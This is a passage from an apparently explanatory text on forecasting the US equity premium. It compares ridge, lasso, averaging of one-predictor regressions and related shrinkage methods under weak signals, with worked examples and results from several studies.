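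The factor $c^*$ depends on the total signal, which is unknown. One could estimate the signal by subtracting the noise contribution from the sum of squared slopes, but in the example this estimate would have a standard error of 0.032, which is larger than the signal itself. The James–Stein formula, a classical way of estimating the factor from the data, would have an expected out-of-sample R² of about 0.35% against the benchmark. Estimating the factor therefore loses more than half of the available gain. Goyal and Welch's learned weights had the same problem, with only one predictor at a time to learn from.

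### How lasso differs

With uncorrelated predictors, lasso moves every estimated slope towards zero by the same amount and drops the predictors whose slopes were smaller than that amount. Ridge shrinks every slope by the same proportion, so it takes most from the largest slopes and never drops a predictor.

The gain from ridge depends on the total signal but not on how many predictors share it, whereas that number greatly affects the gain from lasso. The table extends the example with 15 predictors and 240 observations. It shows each method's expected out-of-sample R² against the benchmark, in percent, when the forecaster knows the best penalty for that method.

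| Total signal | Spread over | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | All 15 predictors equally | −3.16 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 0.03 | One predictor | −3.16 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | All 15 predictors equally | −5.20 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | One predictor | −5.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

When the whole signal of 0.03 comes from one predictor, its slope is 2.7 standard errors from zero, so lasso can usually separate it from the fourteen useless ones and does better than ridge. When all fifteen share the signal, most of the slopes that lasso keeps are too large by chance.

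With a total signal of 0.01 spread evenly, the best lasso penalty is so heavy that lasso drops every predictor in most samples and simply forecasts the average. Ridge still has a small gain. In the last row, ridge is slightly ahead even though fourteen of the fifteen slopes are exactly zero. The one real slope is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, too small to stand out reliably among fourteen noisy estimates.

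This largely fits the usual advice about the two methods. According to the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), lasso suits problems in which a few coefficients matter, ridge suits many small coefficients, and elastic net, which uses both penalties, can handle either if well tuned. *The Risk of Machine Learning* (2017) recommends ridge where there is no reason to expect many coefficients of exactly zero, although lasso was less prone to very bad results across the cases studied. Ridge did badly in those cases when some coefficients were large, because shrinking every coefficient by the same proportion cannot suit both large and small ones. The table also shows that the size of the signal matters, as well as the number of predictors that share it.

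### A theory of weak signals

Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, turned this observation into a general theory. They let the number of predictors $p$ grow at least in proportion to the number of observations $n$, while the total signal shrinks towards zero. Their benchmark is a forecast of zero, which uses none of the predictors.

They call signals weak if the zero forecast is, in the limit, as good as the best possible forecast made with knowledge of the distribution from which the coefficients came. More exactly, each forecast adds some squared error to the unavoidable noise, and the ratio of these added errors must approach one.

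A method can still have a slightly smaller error when the ratio is close to one. In the notation above, the best forecaster captures a share $S/(S+V)$ of the signal. That share approaches zero as the signal becomes very small relative to the error in estimating it, but the gain stays positive. Shen and Xiu therefore study the difference between the errors and scale it up so that it doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

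**Ridge.** In these magnified units, with all the constants in the model set to one, ridge's squared error minus that of the zero forecast approaches

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2} - \frac{2}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty as a multiple of the best one. A negative value means that ridge wins. The expression is −1 at the best penalty and −0.75 at twice the best penalty, but it is zero at half of it and rises without limit as the penalty disappears. With very weak signals, then, it is much safer to shrink too much than too little. Tipton found the opposite in simulations where the predictors explained between 10% and 90% of the variance, since heavy shrinkage there throws away a signal worth keeping.

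A heavy penalty also pulls the forecast toward zero. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) shows that the best ridge forecast approaches zero as the signal disappears.

When there are more predictors than observations, infinitely many sets of slopes fit the sample perfectly. Ridge with a vanishing penalty picks the set with the smallest sum of squared slopes. This limited shrinkage can be enough when signals are strong. When they are weak, fitting all the noise in the sample makes the slopes far too large, and the forecast is less accurate than predicting zero. Every other linear rule that fits the sample perfectly has even larger slopes, so Shen and Xiu conclude that it fails too. Their result doesn't cover models with many parameters and an explicit ridge penalty, such as most random-feature models.

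Shen and Xiu prove that, with probability approaching one as the sample grows, lasso does not beat the zero forecast at any penalty. The loss comes from the useless predictors that lasso selects, not from the true ones it misses, since the zero forecast omits those too. A heavier penalty excludes more of the useless predictors, but one heavy enough to prevent the loss excludes every predictor.

They also consider an extreme case in which only one of many predictors has any effect. If that effect is small enough, the largest estimated coefficient among the useless predictors will almost certainly exceed it. Lasso then cannot include the real predictor without also adding a larger error, so with high probability no penalty makes it beat setting every coefficient to zero. Ridge beats that benchmark at some penalty with a probability of at least one half, but this is a modest result because it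 lets the forecaster choose the penalty with hindsight.

Shen and Xiu say that elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to lasso, still does worse than ridge when signals are weak, though they leave out the formal argument.

**Choosing the penalty.** Forecasters mostly use cross-validation. They divide the sample into, say, ten parts, estimate the slopes on nine, and record the errors on the tenth. After repeating this for each part, they choose the penalty with the smallest total error. Shen and Xiu prove that this works with weak signals, even though the best penalty grows without limit as the signal shrinks, at a rate the forecaster doesn't know. The ratio between the penalty that cross-validation selects for ridge and the best one approaches one, and the loss from using the selected penalty disappears even in magnified units.

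The proof requires independent observations, which is a serious restriction for the equity premium. Valuation ratios change slowly, so a left-out month is very similar to the months around it. The proof also relies on large samples. With 15 predictors and 240 months, no method can reliably find the best penalty because the signal is too hard to measure.

Shen and Xiu's other results allow for some dependence over time and between predictors, but not for predictors that are almost exact combinations of each other, as several of the standard predictors are, including the term spread. The zero benchmark is less of a problem, because Shen and Xiu show that ridge also improves on an estimated benchmark, such as an average, if one leaves the average unpenalised and applies ridge to what remains.

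### Why most of the signal goes uncollected

The formula for the best gain, $S^2/(S+V)$, becomes simpler when the signal is much smaller than the cost of estimation. It is then close to $S^2/V$, and dividing by the variance gives approximately

$$R^2_{OS} \approx \frac{n}{p}\,(R^2_{true})^2$$

Shen and Xiu prove this for ridge with the best penalty, measured against the zero forecast. In their version, the right-hand side has an extra factor, which equals one for uncorrelated predictors of equal variance and is higher for correlated ones.

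Ridge's out-of-sample R² is proportional to the square of the true R², so it is very small when the true R² is small. With as many predictors as observations and a true R² of 5%, ridge would have an out-of-sample R² of 0.25%. Halving the true R² divides the out-of-sample R² by four. Doubling the number of predictors without adding any signal halves it, which is a good reason not to include every proposed variable.

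Equity premium forecasters are usually in a better position because they have many more observations than predictors. With 15 uncorrelated predictors, fifty years of monthly data and a true R² of 1%, the full formula gives an out-of-sample R² of about 0.3%. Even with the best penalty and slopes that never change, the forecast would miss more than two thirds of the predictable variation. True predictability can therefore be much higher than a tiny out-of-sample R² suggests, but forecasters cannot use the additional predictability without more data or better information about the slopes.

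### Shen and Xiu's simulations

Shen and Xiu checked the theory on simulated samples with 500 observations and 300 predictors. They generated 1,000 samples for each setting and chose the penalties by ten-fold cross-validation. The table shows the quartiles of each method's squared error minus that of the zero forecast, in the magnified units, so negative numbers mean the method beat the zero forecast. The units depend on the size of the signal, so only numbers with the same true R² are comparable.

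| Non-zero coefficients, approx. | True R² (%) | Lasso: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Ridge: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.98 | −0.92, −0.54, −0.17 |
| 60 | 5 | −0.13, 0.00, 0.52 | −0.99, −0.50, −0.13 |
| 6 | 5 | −6.54, −2.05, 0.00 | −1.30, −0.23, 0.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.70 | −0.61, 0.00, 0.63 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.51, −0.41, −0.33 | −0.38, −0.30, −0.23 |

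With a true R² of 5% and at least 60 relevant predictors, ridge beat the zero forecast in more than three quarters of samples. Lasso usually did no better than the zero forecast, and in 36% to 40% of samples its own forecast was zero. With a true R² of 50% and 60 relevant predictors, lasso beat ridge.

The two rows with six relevant predictors show the limits of the theory in samples of this size. At a true R² of 5%, lasso did much better than ridge because each of the six predictors was strong enough to find. At 2%, that advantage was gone, as the theory predicts, but ridge didn't help much either. Its median was zero, and its losses were about as large as its gains. By the formula above, even the best penalty would give ridge an out-of-sample R² of less than 0.1% in that case, and cross-validation can easily lose that much by choosing the wrong penalty.

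Shen and Xiu also tried more flexible methods. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Boosting adds small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. At a true R² of 5%, random forests beat a forecast of zero in more than half of the samples, while boosting did poorly. The forests used all 300 predictors on average, and boosting used about 28. Neural networks did well with a penalty on squared weights and badly with one on absolute weights. Shen and Xiu have no theorems for these methods, but the results follow the same pattern as ridge and lasso.

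### The test on the equity premium

Shen and Xiu then applied the same methods to annual data on the US equity premium from 1948 to 2021, with 16 of Goyal and Welch's predictors. Their expanding window starts with 1948–1964 and gives 57 forecasts, for 1965 to 2021. The benchmark is the historical average since 1948 rather than zero.

| Method | Out-of-sample R² against the historical average (%) |
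|---|---|
| Neural network, squared penalty | 1.41 |
| Random forest | 1.30 |
| Ridge | 0.80 |
| Neural network, absolute penalty | −10.31 |
| Lasso | −12.19 |
| Boosted trees | −14.21 |
| Least squares | −81.08 |

The methods ranked as the theory would predict. All three that spread small weights over many predictors beat the average, and the three that tend to select a few did much worse than it. Least squares did about as badly as Goyal and Welch's kitchen-sink regression did from 1965 onwards, without their deduction for the number of coefficients. Its first estimates used 17 observations to fit 16 slopes and an intercept.

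Still, 57 forecasts are very few. Suppose that a forecast departs from the historical average by the right amount on average. The standard error of its out-of-sample R² over $N$ periods is then roughly

$$2\sqrt{\frac{R^2_{OS}}{N}}$$

For a true value of 0.80% and 57 years, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, three times the estimate. The gain would reach two standard errors only after about 2,000 years of annual forecasts. The Clark–West test is more sensitive, but its expected t-statistic is still only about 0.7. The test therefore cannot establish that ridge, random forests or the neural network beat the average, and the differences between those three are uninformative.

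The losses are more informative. By a similar calculation, the standard error for least squares is roughly 24 points, so its loss of 81 is hard to attribute to bad luck. Lasso's loss is 12 points with a standard error of about 9, so it probably was worse than the average, but the evidence from this dataset alone is not strong. Shen and Xiu write that ridge significantly outperformed lasso here, but they don't report a standard error. The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all forecast the same 57 returns from the same predictors.

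The choice of benchmark could matter more than the choice between ridge and the average. An average that starts in 1948 covers only 17 years by 1965. If the true mean premium and the variance had been constant since 1871, an average of all returns since then would be expected to score about 1.7% against the shorter one, more than any method in the table. Ridge starts from the same short average, so this doesn't count against its use of the predictors. But an investor might have gained as much by using a longer history, as Campbell and Thompson did.

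Some of the small gains may also reflect hindsight. The equity share of new issues contributed most to ridge's accuracy, followed by the dividend-price ratio. In Welch and colleagues' tests, the equity share did far worse when they allowed for a publication delay. Shen and Xiu also chose the tuning-parameter ranges for the random forest and the neural networks based on cross-validation performance, and used different ranges for different datasets.

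They ran the same comparison on five other economic datasets, including one on the returns of individual stocks. Ridge was more accurate than lasso in four of them, and lasso was very slightly ahead in forecasts of industrial production. These results are stronger evidence for preferring ridge to lasso in economic data generally than the equity premium test alone, but they don't show whether ridge beats the historical average for the stock market.

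### Is sparsity an illusion?

Lasso's poor record could mean that many predictors matter a little, or that only a few matter but their effects are too small to find. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tried to measure directly how many predictors belong in a model. They used six datasets, and Shen and Xiu later took five of their own datasets from the same source.

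In their model, each coefficient is non-zero with probability $q$. Non-zero coefficients come from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose variance determines how much the model shrinks them. The model estimates both $q$ and the variance from the data, starting from the assumption that all values of $q$ are equally likely. If $q$ is near zero, only a few predictors have non-zero coefficients. If $q$ is one, every predictor is included and the model is a form of ridge regression.

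Only the dataset on crime rates in US states clearly favoured a small model. In the other five, the estimates either favoured larger models or left it very uncertain which predictors to include. Giannone and colleagues concluded that researchers who insist on a small model will often find one, and called this an "illusion of sparsity".

The equity premium data provide very little support for that conclusion. With 16 predictors and annual data from 1948 to 2015, the most likely value of $q$ was one, but its distribution had hardly moved from the starting assumption. Forecast accuracy was also nearly the same for models of all sizes. Giannone and colleagues attribute this to the low predictability of the premium and the small number of observations. Their paper is therefore weak evidence that many variables predict the stock market.

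Their simulations suggest that such data could not have settled the question. They generated samples with 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. When the predictors together explained only 5% of the variance, the most likely value of $q$ was usually close to zero, so the method tended to overstate sparsity. Its estimates became much more accurate when the predictors explained 25% or 50%, but no one expects that much predictability in annual stock returns.

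Shen and Xiu agree with the practical warning, but they argue that ridge can beat lasso even when most true coefficients are zero, so comparing the two methods' forecasts doesn't reveal how many predictors matter. The last row of the 15-predictor table above is a simple example. Their explanation is the safer one for the equity premium, because there is good evidence that the signals are weak but not of how many there are.

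Whether a model is sparse also depends on how one writes it. If only the term spread matters, a regression on the term spread and the bill rate has one non-zero slope, but a regression on the long-term yield and the bill rate, which contains the same information, has two. Giannone and colleagues point out that one can always find a combination of the predictors after the fact that makes a model sparse. Least-squares forecasts are the same for both regressions, but ridge and lasso forecasts are not, so a forecaster who uses ridge or lasso has to decide which version of each variable to include.

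### Where a few signals are strong

The case for lasso is much stronger in markets where predictors are few, strong and short-lived. *Sparse Signals in the Cross-Section of Returns* (Chinco, Clark-Joseph and Ye, 2019) used it to forecast the returns of individual New York Stock Exchange stocks one minute ahead. The candidate predictors were the returns of all the other listed stocks in each of the previous three minutes, more than 6,000 in all, and each estimate used only 30 minutes of data.

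For 50 minutes on 6 October 2010, for example, the past returns of Family Dollar, a discount chain, predicted the returns of a fifth of the oil and gas industry. Nobody would have thought to test that relation in advance. Least squares could not have found it in time either, because a regression on all 2,191 stocks needs at least 2,191 minutes of data, or nearly six trading days.

Chinco and colleagues made forecasts for 250 randomly chosen stocks on each trading day from 2005 to 2012. Adding lasso to a standard model raised the out-of-sample fit by at least 1.2 percentage points. A trading strategy based on the forecasts had a yearly Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation) of 1.8 after trading costs.

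They describe their approach as a bet on sparsity, and say that it would not work if there were no signals or more than about 30 of them. The bet also requires very strong signals. Among 6,000 unrelated series, the one that best matches a given stock over 30 minutes would have a correlation of about 0.6 with it by chance. Stock returns are related to each other, so the actual figure is probably somewhat lower, but a real predictor still has to stand out from chance correlations of roughly that size. The highest in-sample R² among the single predictors of the equity premium in the tables above is 12.82%, for accruals, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36 over several decades.

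Chinco and colleagues prefer ordinary least squares to lasso for predictors that a researcher can identify by economic reasoning and that keep working for a long time. That is sensible for one or two such variables with plenty of data, but the usual equity premium predictors are more numerous, and their slopes are neither large nor clearly stable.

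## Averaging forecasts from one-predictor models

Ridge regression can beat the historical average even when every signal is weak, but the forecaster has to choose a penalty, and a few decades of returns are too noisy to show which is best. Averaging the forecasts of many one-predictor regressions avoids that choice. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) proposed this approach in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction* as an answer to Goyal and Welch, arguing that relying on a single regression is risky because the right model is uncertain and may change.

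### The method, step by step

Rapach and colleagues used quarterly US data from 1947 to 2005 and 15 predictors, and their forecasts began in 1965. For the plain mean, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the 72 quarters from 1947 to 1964 and run 15 separate regressions, each with a constant and one predictor.
2. Put the latest value of each predictor into its own equation. This gives 15 forecasts for the first quarter of 1965.
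3. Average the 15 forecasts.
4. Repeat every quarter with an expanding window until the end of 2005.

This produces 164 forecasts. Rapach and colleagues also tried other ways of averaging in step 3. Suppose five models forecast premiums of −4%, 3%, 5%, 6% and 10%. Their mean is 4%. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts, which gives 4.7%, and the median is 5%. Both limit the influence of a single badly wrong forecast.

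Another option is to give more weight to models that have done well. Thomadakis (2016), in *Do Combination Forecasts Outperform the Historical Average?*, sets out the usual formula. The weight on model $j$ is

$$w_{j,t} = \frac{1/D_{j,t}}{\sum_i 1/D_{i,t}}, \qquad D_{j,t} = \sum_{s<t} \theta^{\,t-1-s}\,(r_{s+1} - \hat r_{j,s})^2$$

where $D_{j,t}$ is the sum of the model's past squared errors and $\theta$ discounts the older ones. With $\theta = 1$, all past errors count equally. With $\theta = 0.9$ and quarterly data, an error from two and a half years earlier counts about a third as much as the latest one. The forecaster needs some past forecasts to compute the first weights, and Rapach and colleagues used the beginning of their out-of-sample period for this.

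These weights are usually close to equal because every model misses the same unforecastable part of the return, which makes their squared errors similar. If one model's average squared error is 100 and another's is 105, their weights are 51.2% and 48.8%.

Rapach and colleagues found that combining forecasts gave gains over the historical average that were consistent over time and statistically significant by the Clark–West test. With 164 forecasts that depart from the average by the right amount, the expected t-statistic reaches 1.645, the one-sided 5% critical value, at an out-of-sample R² of about 1.6%. The t-statistic does not depend on the scale of the departures, so a method that departs too little from the average can be significant at a lower R². If its departures were a third of the right size, an R² of 0.9% would be enough.

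They found the gains large enough to matter to an investor and gave two explanations for them. Combining uses information from many variables while making the forecasts much less volatile, and the combined forecasts are linked to the real economy. The link is reassuring, since many theories imply that investors demand a higher premium in bad times, but the lower volatility is probably the main reason for the accuracy.

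### Why the mean beats its average member

For any set of forecasts and any outcome $r$, the squared error of the mean forecast $\hat r_C$ is

$$(r - \hat r_C)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j (r - \hat r_j)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j (\hat r_j - \hat r_C)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of forecasts. The first term is the average squared error of the individual models, and the second measures how much they disagree.

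In the five-model example, suppose the actual premium is 8%. The individual squared errors are 144, 25, 9, 4 and 4, which average 37.2. The forecasts' squared distances from their mean average 21.2. The mean forecast's squared error is the difference between these two averages, 16.

The mean is therefore never less accurate than its average member. It can still be less accurate than the best member, as it is here, but to use that model the forecaster would have had to know in advance which one it was. The mean also isn't guaranteed to beat the historical average. The typical one-predictor regression is less accurate than that benchmark, so the mean beats it only if the models' forecasts differ enough to make up the gap. Denk and Löffler (2024), in *Predicting the Equity Premium with Combination Forecasts*, find no predictive ability in recent decades and attribute the decline partly to forecast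 errors that have become more correlated.

### Equal weights as shrinkage

A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data. Each one-predictor forecast therefore equals the historical average plus the slope times the predictor's distance from its own average, and the mean of all $K$ forecasts is

$$\hat r_C = \bar r + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \hat b_j\,(x_j - \bar x_j)$$

If the predictors are uncorrelated, these slopes are the same as those in the kitchen-sink regression. Averaging the forecasts then divides every kitchen-sink slope by $K$, because each forecast contains a single predictor. With 15 predictors, the average includes only a fifteenth of each predictor's estimated effect.

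The expected gain follows from the formula for a common shrinkage factor, with $c = 1/K$:

$$\frac{2S}{K} - \frac{1}{K^2}\left(S + \frac{K\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

In the running example, with 15 predictors, 240 months and a total signal of 0.03, the gain is 0.0040 − 0.0004, or 0.0036. The averaged forecast's expected out-of-sample R² against the historical average is +0.35%, compared with −3.2% for least squares and 0.9% for ridge with the best penalty. The James–Stein formula gives about the same R² as averaging, so here the forecaster would gain nothing by estimating the right amount of shrinkage.

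Averaging performs relatively better when the signal is weaker. With a total signal of 0.01, its expected R² is 0.10%, against 0.14% for ridge with the best penalty. If the predictors are all useless, averaging loses 0.03%, compared with 6.25% for least squares. Its expected R² is zero when the predictors truly explain about 0.2% of the variance. This threshold is roughly half the loss from estimating one slope, and it hardly depends on the number of predictors.

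The number of predictors affects the size of the gain. Adding 15 useless predictors to the example would lower the expected R² from 0.35% to 0.18%, because each useful slope would then get a weight of only 1/30. The amount of shrinkage thus depends on how many variables the forecaster includes, which need not reflect how much signal they carry.

### What happens when predictors are correlated

The standard predictors are substantially correlated. In a chapter of *Machine Learning for Asset Management*, edited by Jurczenko (2020), Rapach and Zhou explain that averaging changes the kitchen-sink regression in two ways. It replaces the slopes of the joint regression with those of one-predictor regressions, then divides them by the number of predictors.

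Replacing joint slopes with one-predictor slopes matters when predictors are correlated, because the data contain little information about their separate effects. In Rapach and Zhou's monthly data, the joint slopes often reached extreme values, and those on the dividend-price ratio and the bill rate often had the wrong sign. The one-predictor slopes were generally much more stable. They are biased because each also picks up the effects of correlated predictors, but the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

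The predictors' movements can be divided into uncorrelated components. If every pair of predictors has the same positive correlation, the main component is the movement they all share, and the others are differences between predictors. The average forecast keeps a share of each component's effect equal to that component's share of the predictors' total variance. With 15 predictors and a correlation of 0.5, the common movement accounts for 8/15 of the variance, so the average keeps 53% of its effect but only 3% of the effect of each difference.

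The table applies this to the running example. The last two columns give the average forecast's expected out-of-sample R² relative to the historical average, first when the whole signal is in the common movement and then when it is all in the gaps.

| Correlation between predictors | Common movement kept (%) | Each gap kept (%) | R², signal in common movement (%) | R², signal in gaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
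| 0 | 7 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 5 | 1.43 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 3 | 2.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 77 | 2 | 2.51 | −0.14 |

Correlation therefore helps a good deal if returns respond to what the predictors have in common, such as the general level of share prices relative to fundamentals. It hurts if returns respond to a difference between predictors, such as the term spread, and the list includes the two yields but not the spread itself. Ridge also keeps more of the common movement than of the differences, but the imbalance is less extreme. With a correlation of 0.5 and a penalty of 500, it would keep 79% of the common movement and 19% of each difference.

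Equal weights thus favor the kinds of predictor that appear most often in the list. With five valuation ratios and one measure of volatility, valuation has much more influence on the combined forecast than volatility. Adding a sixth ratio would increase that influence further, even if the ratio contained almost no new information.

### How much to mix with the benchmark

Clark and McCracken (2006), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, studied a simpler mixture, with one forecast from a small benchmark model and one from a larger model that contains it. They assume that the larger model is true but that its extra coefficients are too small for the available data to measure well. With a constant as the benchmark and one predictor in the larger model, the best weight on the benchmark is

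$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{1 + n\,b^2\sigma_x^2/\sigma^2}$$

The ratio in the denominator is the true slope divided by its standard error, all squared. When the slope equals its standard error, the ratio is one, and each forecast should get half the weight. The two models are then equally accurate, and averaging their forecasts halves the avoidable error. As the sample grows, more weight should go to the larger model.

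In Clark and McCracken's setting, the forecaster is certain which model is true, so the only reason for mixing is estimation error. They also note in their 2007 version that the method resembles James–Stein-type shrinkage.

The true slope is unknown, so the forecaster has to use the estimated t-statistic. For the dividend-price ratio, with the t-statistic of 0.84 that Welch and colleagues report, the regression would get 41% of the weight. But a useless predictor's estimated t-statistic is rarely zero, so on average its regression would get about a third of the weight when it should get none. Clark and McCracken acknowledge that no amount of data removes this problem in their setting.

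They tested the method in simulations and on several economic datasets. Mixing the two models was very likely to improve on either one alone, although the gains were often modest. Equal weights typically did at least as well as more complicated ones, and fixing them in advance also avoids the trouble Goyal and Welch had with learned weights.

Giving the larger model a weight of one half can be too much when it has many predictors. In the running example, a forecast halfway between the historical average and the kitchen-sink regression would have an expected R² of 0.67% if the total signal were 0.03, but −0.80% if it were 0.01. Averaging the one-predictor forecasts would give 0.35% in the first case and 0.10% in the second. A forecaster who doesn't know how strong the signal is has good reason to accept the smaller but safer gain from averaging.

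### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights seem wasteful, because they ignore differences in accuracy and correlation between models. In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the weights that minimise the squared error. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the forecast errors, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the best weights that add up to one are

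$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

These weights cannot do worse than equal weights when $\Sigma$ is known, but in many kinds of data they often do worse when $\Sigma$ has to be estimated. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small enough for the error to outweigh it.

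Estimating weights for $m$ forecasts from $T$ observations raises the squared error by a fraction of roughly $(m-1)/T$. For 15 forecasts and 240 months, that is 14/240, or 5.8%. No choice of weights can remove the unpredictable part of returns. In the running example, the predictors truly explain 2.9% of the variance, so even perfect weights could reduce the squared error by at most 2.9%, half the increase that comes from estimating them.

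Estimating the weights freely reduces accuracy so much because it is almost the same as running the kitchen-sink regression. Each one-predictor forecast is a constant plus a multiple of its predictor, so choosing 15 weights is nearly the same as choosing 15 slopes, except that the weights must add up to one, which leaves 14 numbers to estimate. This undoes the shrinkage that made averaging work. Weights based on discounted past errors avoid most of this problem because they ignore the correlations between the models' errors and stay close to equal when the models are about equally accurate.

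Elliott also showed that equal weights are optimal exactly when every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum, which can happen even if the models are not equally accurate. Suppose that two forecasts each have an error variance of 1.0 and their errors have a covariance of 0.8, while a third has an error variance of 1.2 and a covariance of 0.6 with each of the others. Every row adds up to 2.4, so each forecast should get a third of the weight. The third forecast is less accurate, but its errors overlap less with those of the others.

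With many forecasts, equal weights can be almost optimal even if the condition for exact optimality fails. If each forecast's error is a shock common to all forecasts plus a separate part, and the separate parts share no common factor, then equal and optimal weights both average away the separate parts as the number of forecasts grows, leaving only the common shock. For the equity premium, the common shock is the unforecastable part of the return, which makes up nearly all of every model's error.

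Elliott used professional forecasts of US economic growth since 1980. He formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters, estimated the best weights on the first two thirds of each group's record, and compared them with equal weights on the last third. Equal weights were more accurate in over half the groups, often by a wide margin. The groups share many forecasters and years, so they are far from 9,015 independent tests. Still, estimating weights for only three forecasts added much less error than it would for 15.

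### Selecting and shrinking before averaging

If the plain mean shrinks too much, one remedy is to average fewer forecasts. In the 2020 chapter, Rapach and Zhou worry that the mean may "overshrink" and neglect relevant information. Their combination elastic net uses a penalised regression to choose which forecasts to include:

1. Make one-predictor forecasts over a past holdout period, using only the data available at each date.
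2. Regress the actual premiums on these forecasts with an elastic net. Allow no negative weights, so that a forecast can enter only if it was positively related to the outcome.
3. Discard the estimated weights, keep the forecasts that had a positive one, and give each of those the same weight in the new forecast.

The last step is sensible given the combination puzzle, because the forecaster uses the data to choose which models to include but does not rely on the estimated size of the weights. The forecaster sets the penalty with a formula, the corrected Akaike information criterion, which avoids the need to choose how to split the data for cross-validation.

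In the example with 15 predictors and a signal of 0.03, suppose that five of the predictors carry the whole signal. Averaging only those five nearly triples the expected R², from 0.35% to 0.97%, because it divides their slopes by 5 instead of 15. Averaging five predictors picked at random lowers it only to 0.27%. But good selection is difficult when signals are weak, for the same reason that lasso has trouble finding them.

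Rapach and Zhou tested the method on monthly US data with 12 predictors. They used 1927–1946 for the first estimates, 1947–1956 as the first holdout period, and 1957–2018 for the forecasts. They report that the elastic net step substantially improves on the plain mean and gives one of the best forecasts of the US premium to date. The long test period is a strength, but they chose predictors that were already popular with academics and practitioners, including three signals based on recent price trends, so the choice of predictors still benefits from some hindsight.

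Another remedy keeps every forecast but shrinks the estimated weights towards equality. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* uses

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{K}\mathbf{1} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat w$$

where $\hat w$ are the estimated optimal weights. The method estimates $\hat w$ on one period and then chooses $\lambda$, between zero and one, to minimise the squared error on a later period. A $\lambda$ of one gives equal weights. The solution is a simple formula, so the forecaster doesn't have to search over many values.

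The test used 13 predictors and US data from 1996 to 2019. At a one-month horizon, the method had a positive out-of-sample R² against the historical average for every sample split, with a maximum of 5.41%, while equal weights and estimated optimal weights both had a negative R². No method was clearly best at three and six months, and methods that relied more on estimated weights did best at one and two years. The one-month gains were smaller with data to 2024.

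The 5.41% figure should be read with some caution. It is about ten times what usually counts as a good monthly R², and it is the best result among several sample splits. Even if all 288 months had been forecast, its standard error would be about 2.7 points by the rough formula used for Shen and Xiu's results, and the actual test was shorter. At the one-month horizon, $\lambda$ was mostly close to one, which makes the forecasts similar to equal-weighted ones. Because equal-weighted forecasts did worse than the benchmark, the improvement must come from small departures from equal weights or from a few months with larger ones.

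The paper's condition for equal weights, the "Golden Criterion", is the condition Elliott proved in 2011, written in terms of eigenvectors, though the paper presents it as something earlier work had missed. The method for choosing $\lambda$ and the extension of the condition to two periods are new.

Other refinements vary the combination over time or by frequency. *Time-varying Forecast Combination for High-Dimensional Data* (2020) lets the weights change gradually and uses a penalty to drop unhelpful predictors. Letting the weights change doubles the number of coefficients to penalize compared with an ordinary combination. With 13 predictors of US returns, the penalty reduced errors relative to conventional methods. Faria and Verona (2024), in *Forecast combination in the frequency domain*, combine forecasts by frequency because slow and fast movements in returns may not be equally predictable.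 They report markedly more accurate forecasts than standard combination for both the equity premium and economic growth.

These refinements all improve on simpler combinations in the papers that propose them, but those tests mostly use overlapping US data. Researchers can try many variants and are more likely to publish the ones that work, so the reported improvements probably overstate what a new user should expect.

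### Tests in Germany and Canada

Thomadakis tested the same averaging methods outside the US, using nine predictors of monthly German stock returns from 1973 to 2012. None of the methods consistently beat the historical average, either in accuracy or in benefit to an investor. A forecast based on the term spread alone did beat it, with an out-of-sample R² of 0.64% for 1985–2012.

Shrinkage is one possible explanation. Suppose that the term spread truly explains 1% of the variance in monthly returns, that the other eight predictors are useless, and that all nine are uncorrelated. With 250 months of data, the forecast from the term spread alone would have an expected R² of 0.59%, close to what Thomadakis found, but the average of the nine forecasts would have an expected R² of only 0.16%. The average's expected Clark–West t-statistic over those 27 years would be about 0.8. A true gain this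 small would usually go undetected, so the German result does not rule one out.

It also doesn't follow that a German investor should have used the term spread alone, because someone forecasting in 1985 would have had to choose it without knowing that it would be the best of the nine predictors by the end of the sample.

In *Equity Premium Predictability* (2017), Champagne, Chrétien and Coggins obtained a more favourable result for Canada. They used data from 1950 to 1969 to narrow 36 variables down to 25, then forecast monthly premiums from 1970 to mid-2015 with 27 models, including averages with five kinds of weights. The best had an out-of-sample R² of between 1% and 2% against the historical average. If a forecast departs from the historical average by the right amount, an R² of 1.5% over those 546 months would give an expected Clark–West t-statistic of about 2.9, although the best of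 27 models will look somewhat better than it really is.

Averaging lost its predictive ability when Champagne and colleagues used only a few variables, but adding more did not always help. The most accurate forecasts came from the nine predictors with the best statistical record before 1970, and weights that favoured models with good past performance did better than equal weights. So past performance contained some useful information in Canada, provided the forecaster used it to choose among many models or to weight them.

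Joint regressions did badly without restrictions, but they performed about as well as averages once Champagne and colleagues limited the regressions' forecasts to economically plausible values. The most helpful restriction capped the expected premium, based on the highest Sharpe ratio that seems reasonable for the market. This is good evidence that much of the benefit of averaging comes from preventing extreme forecasts, which other forms of shrinkage can also do.

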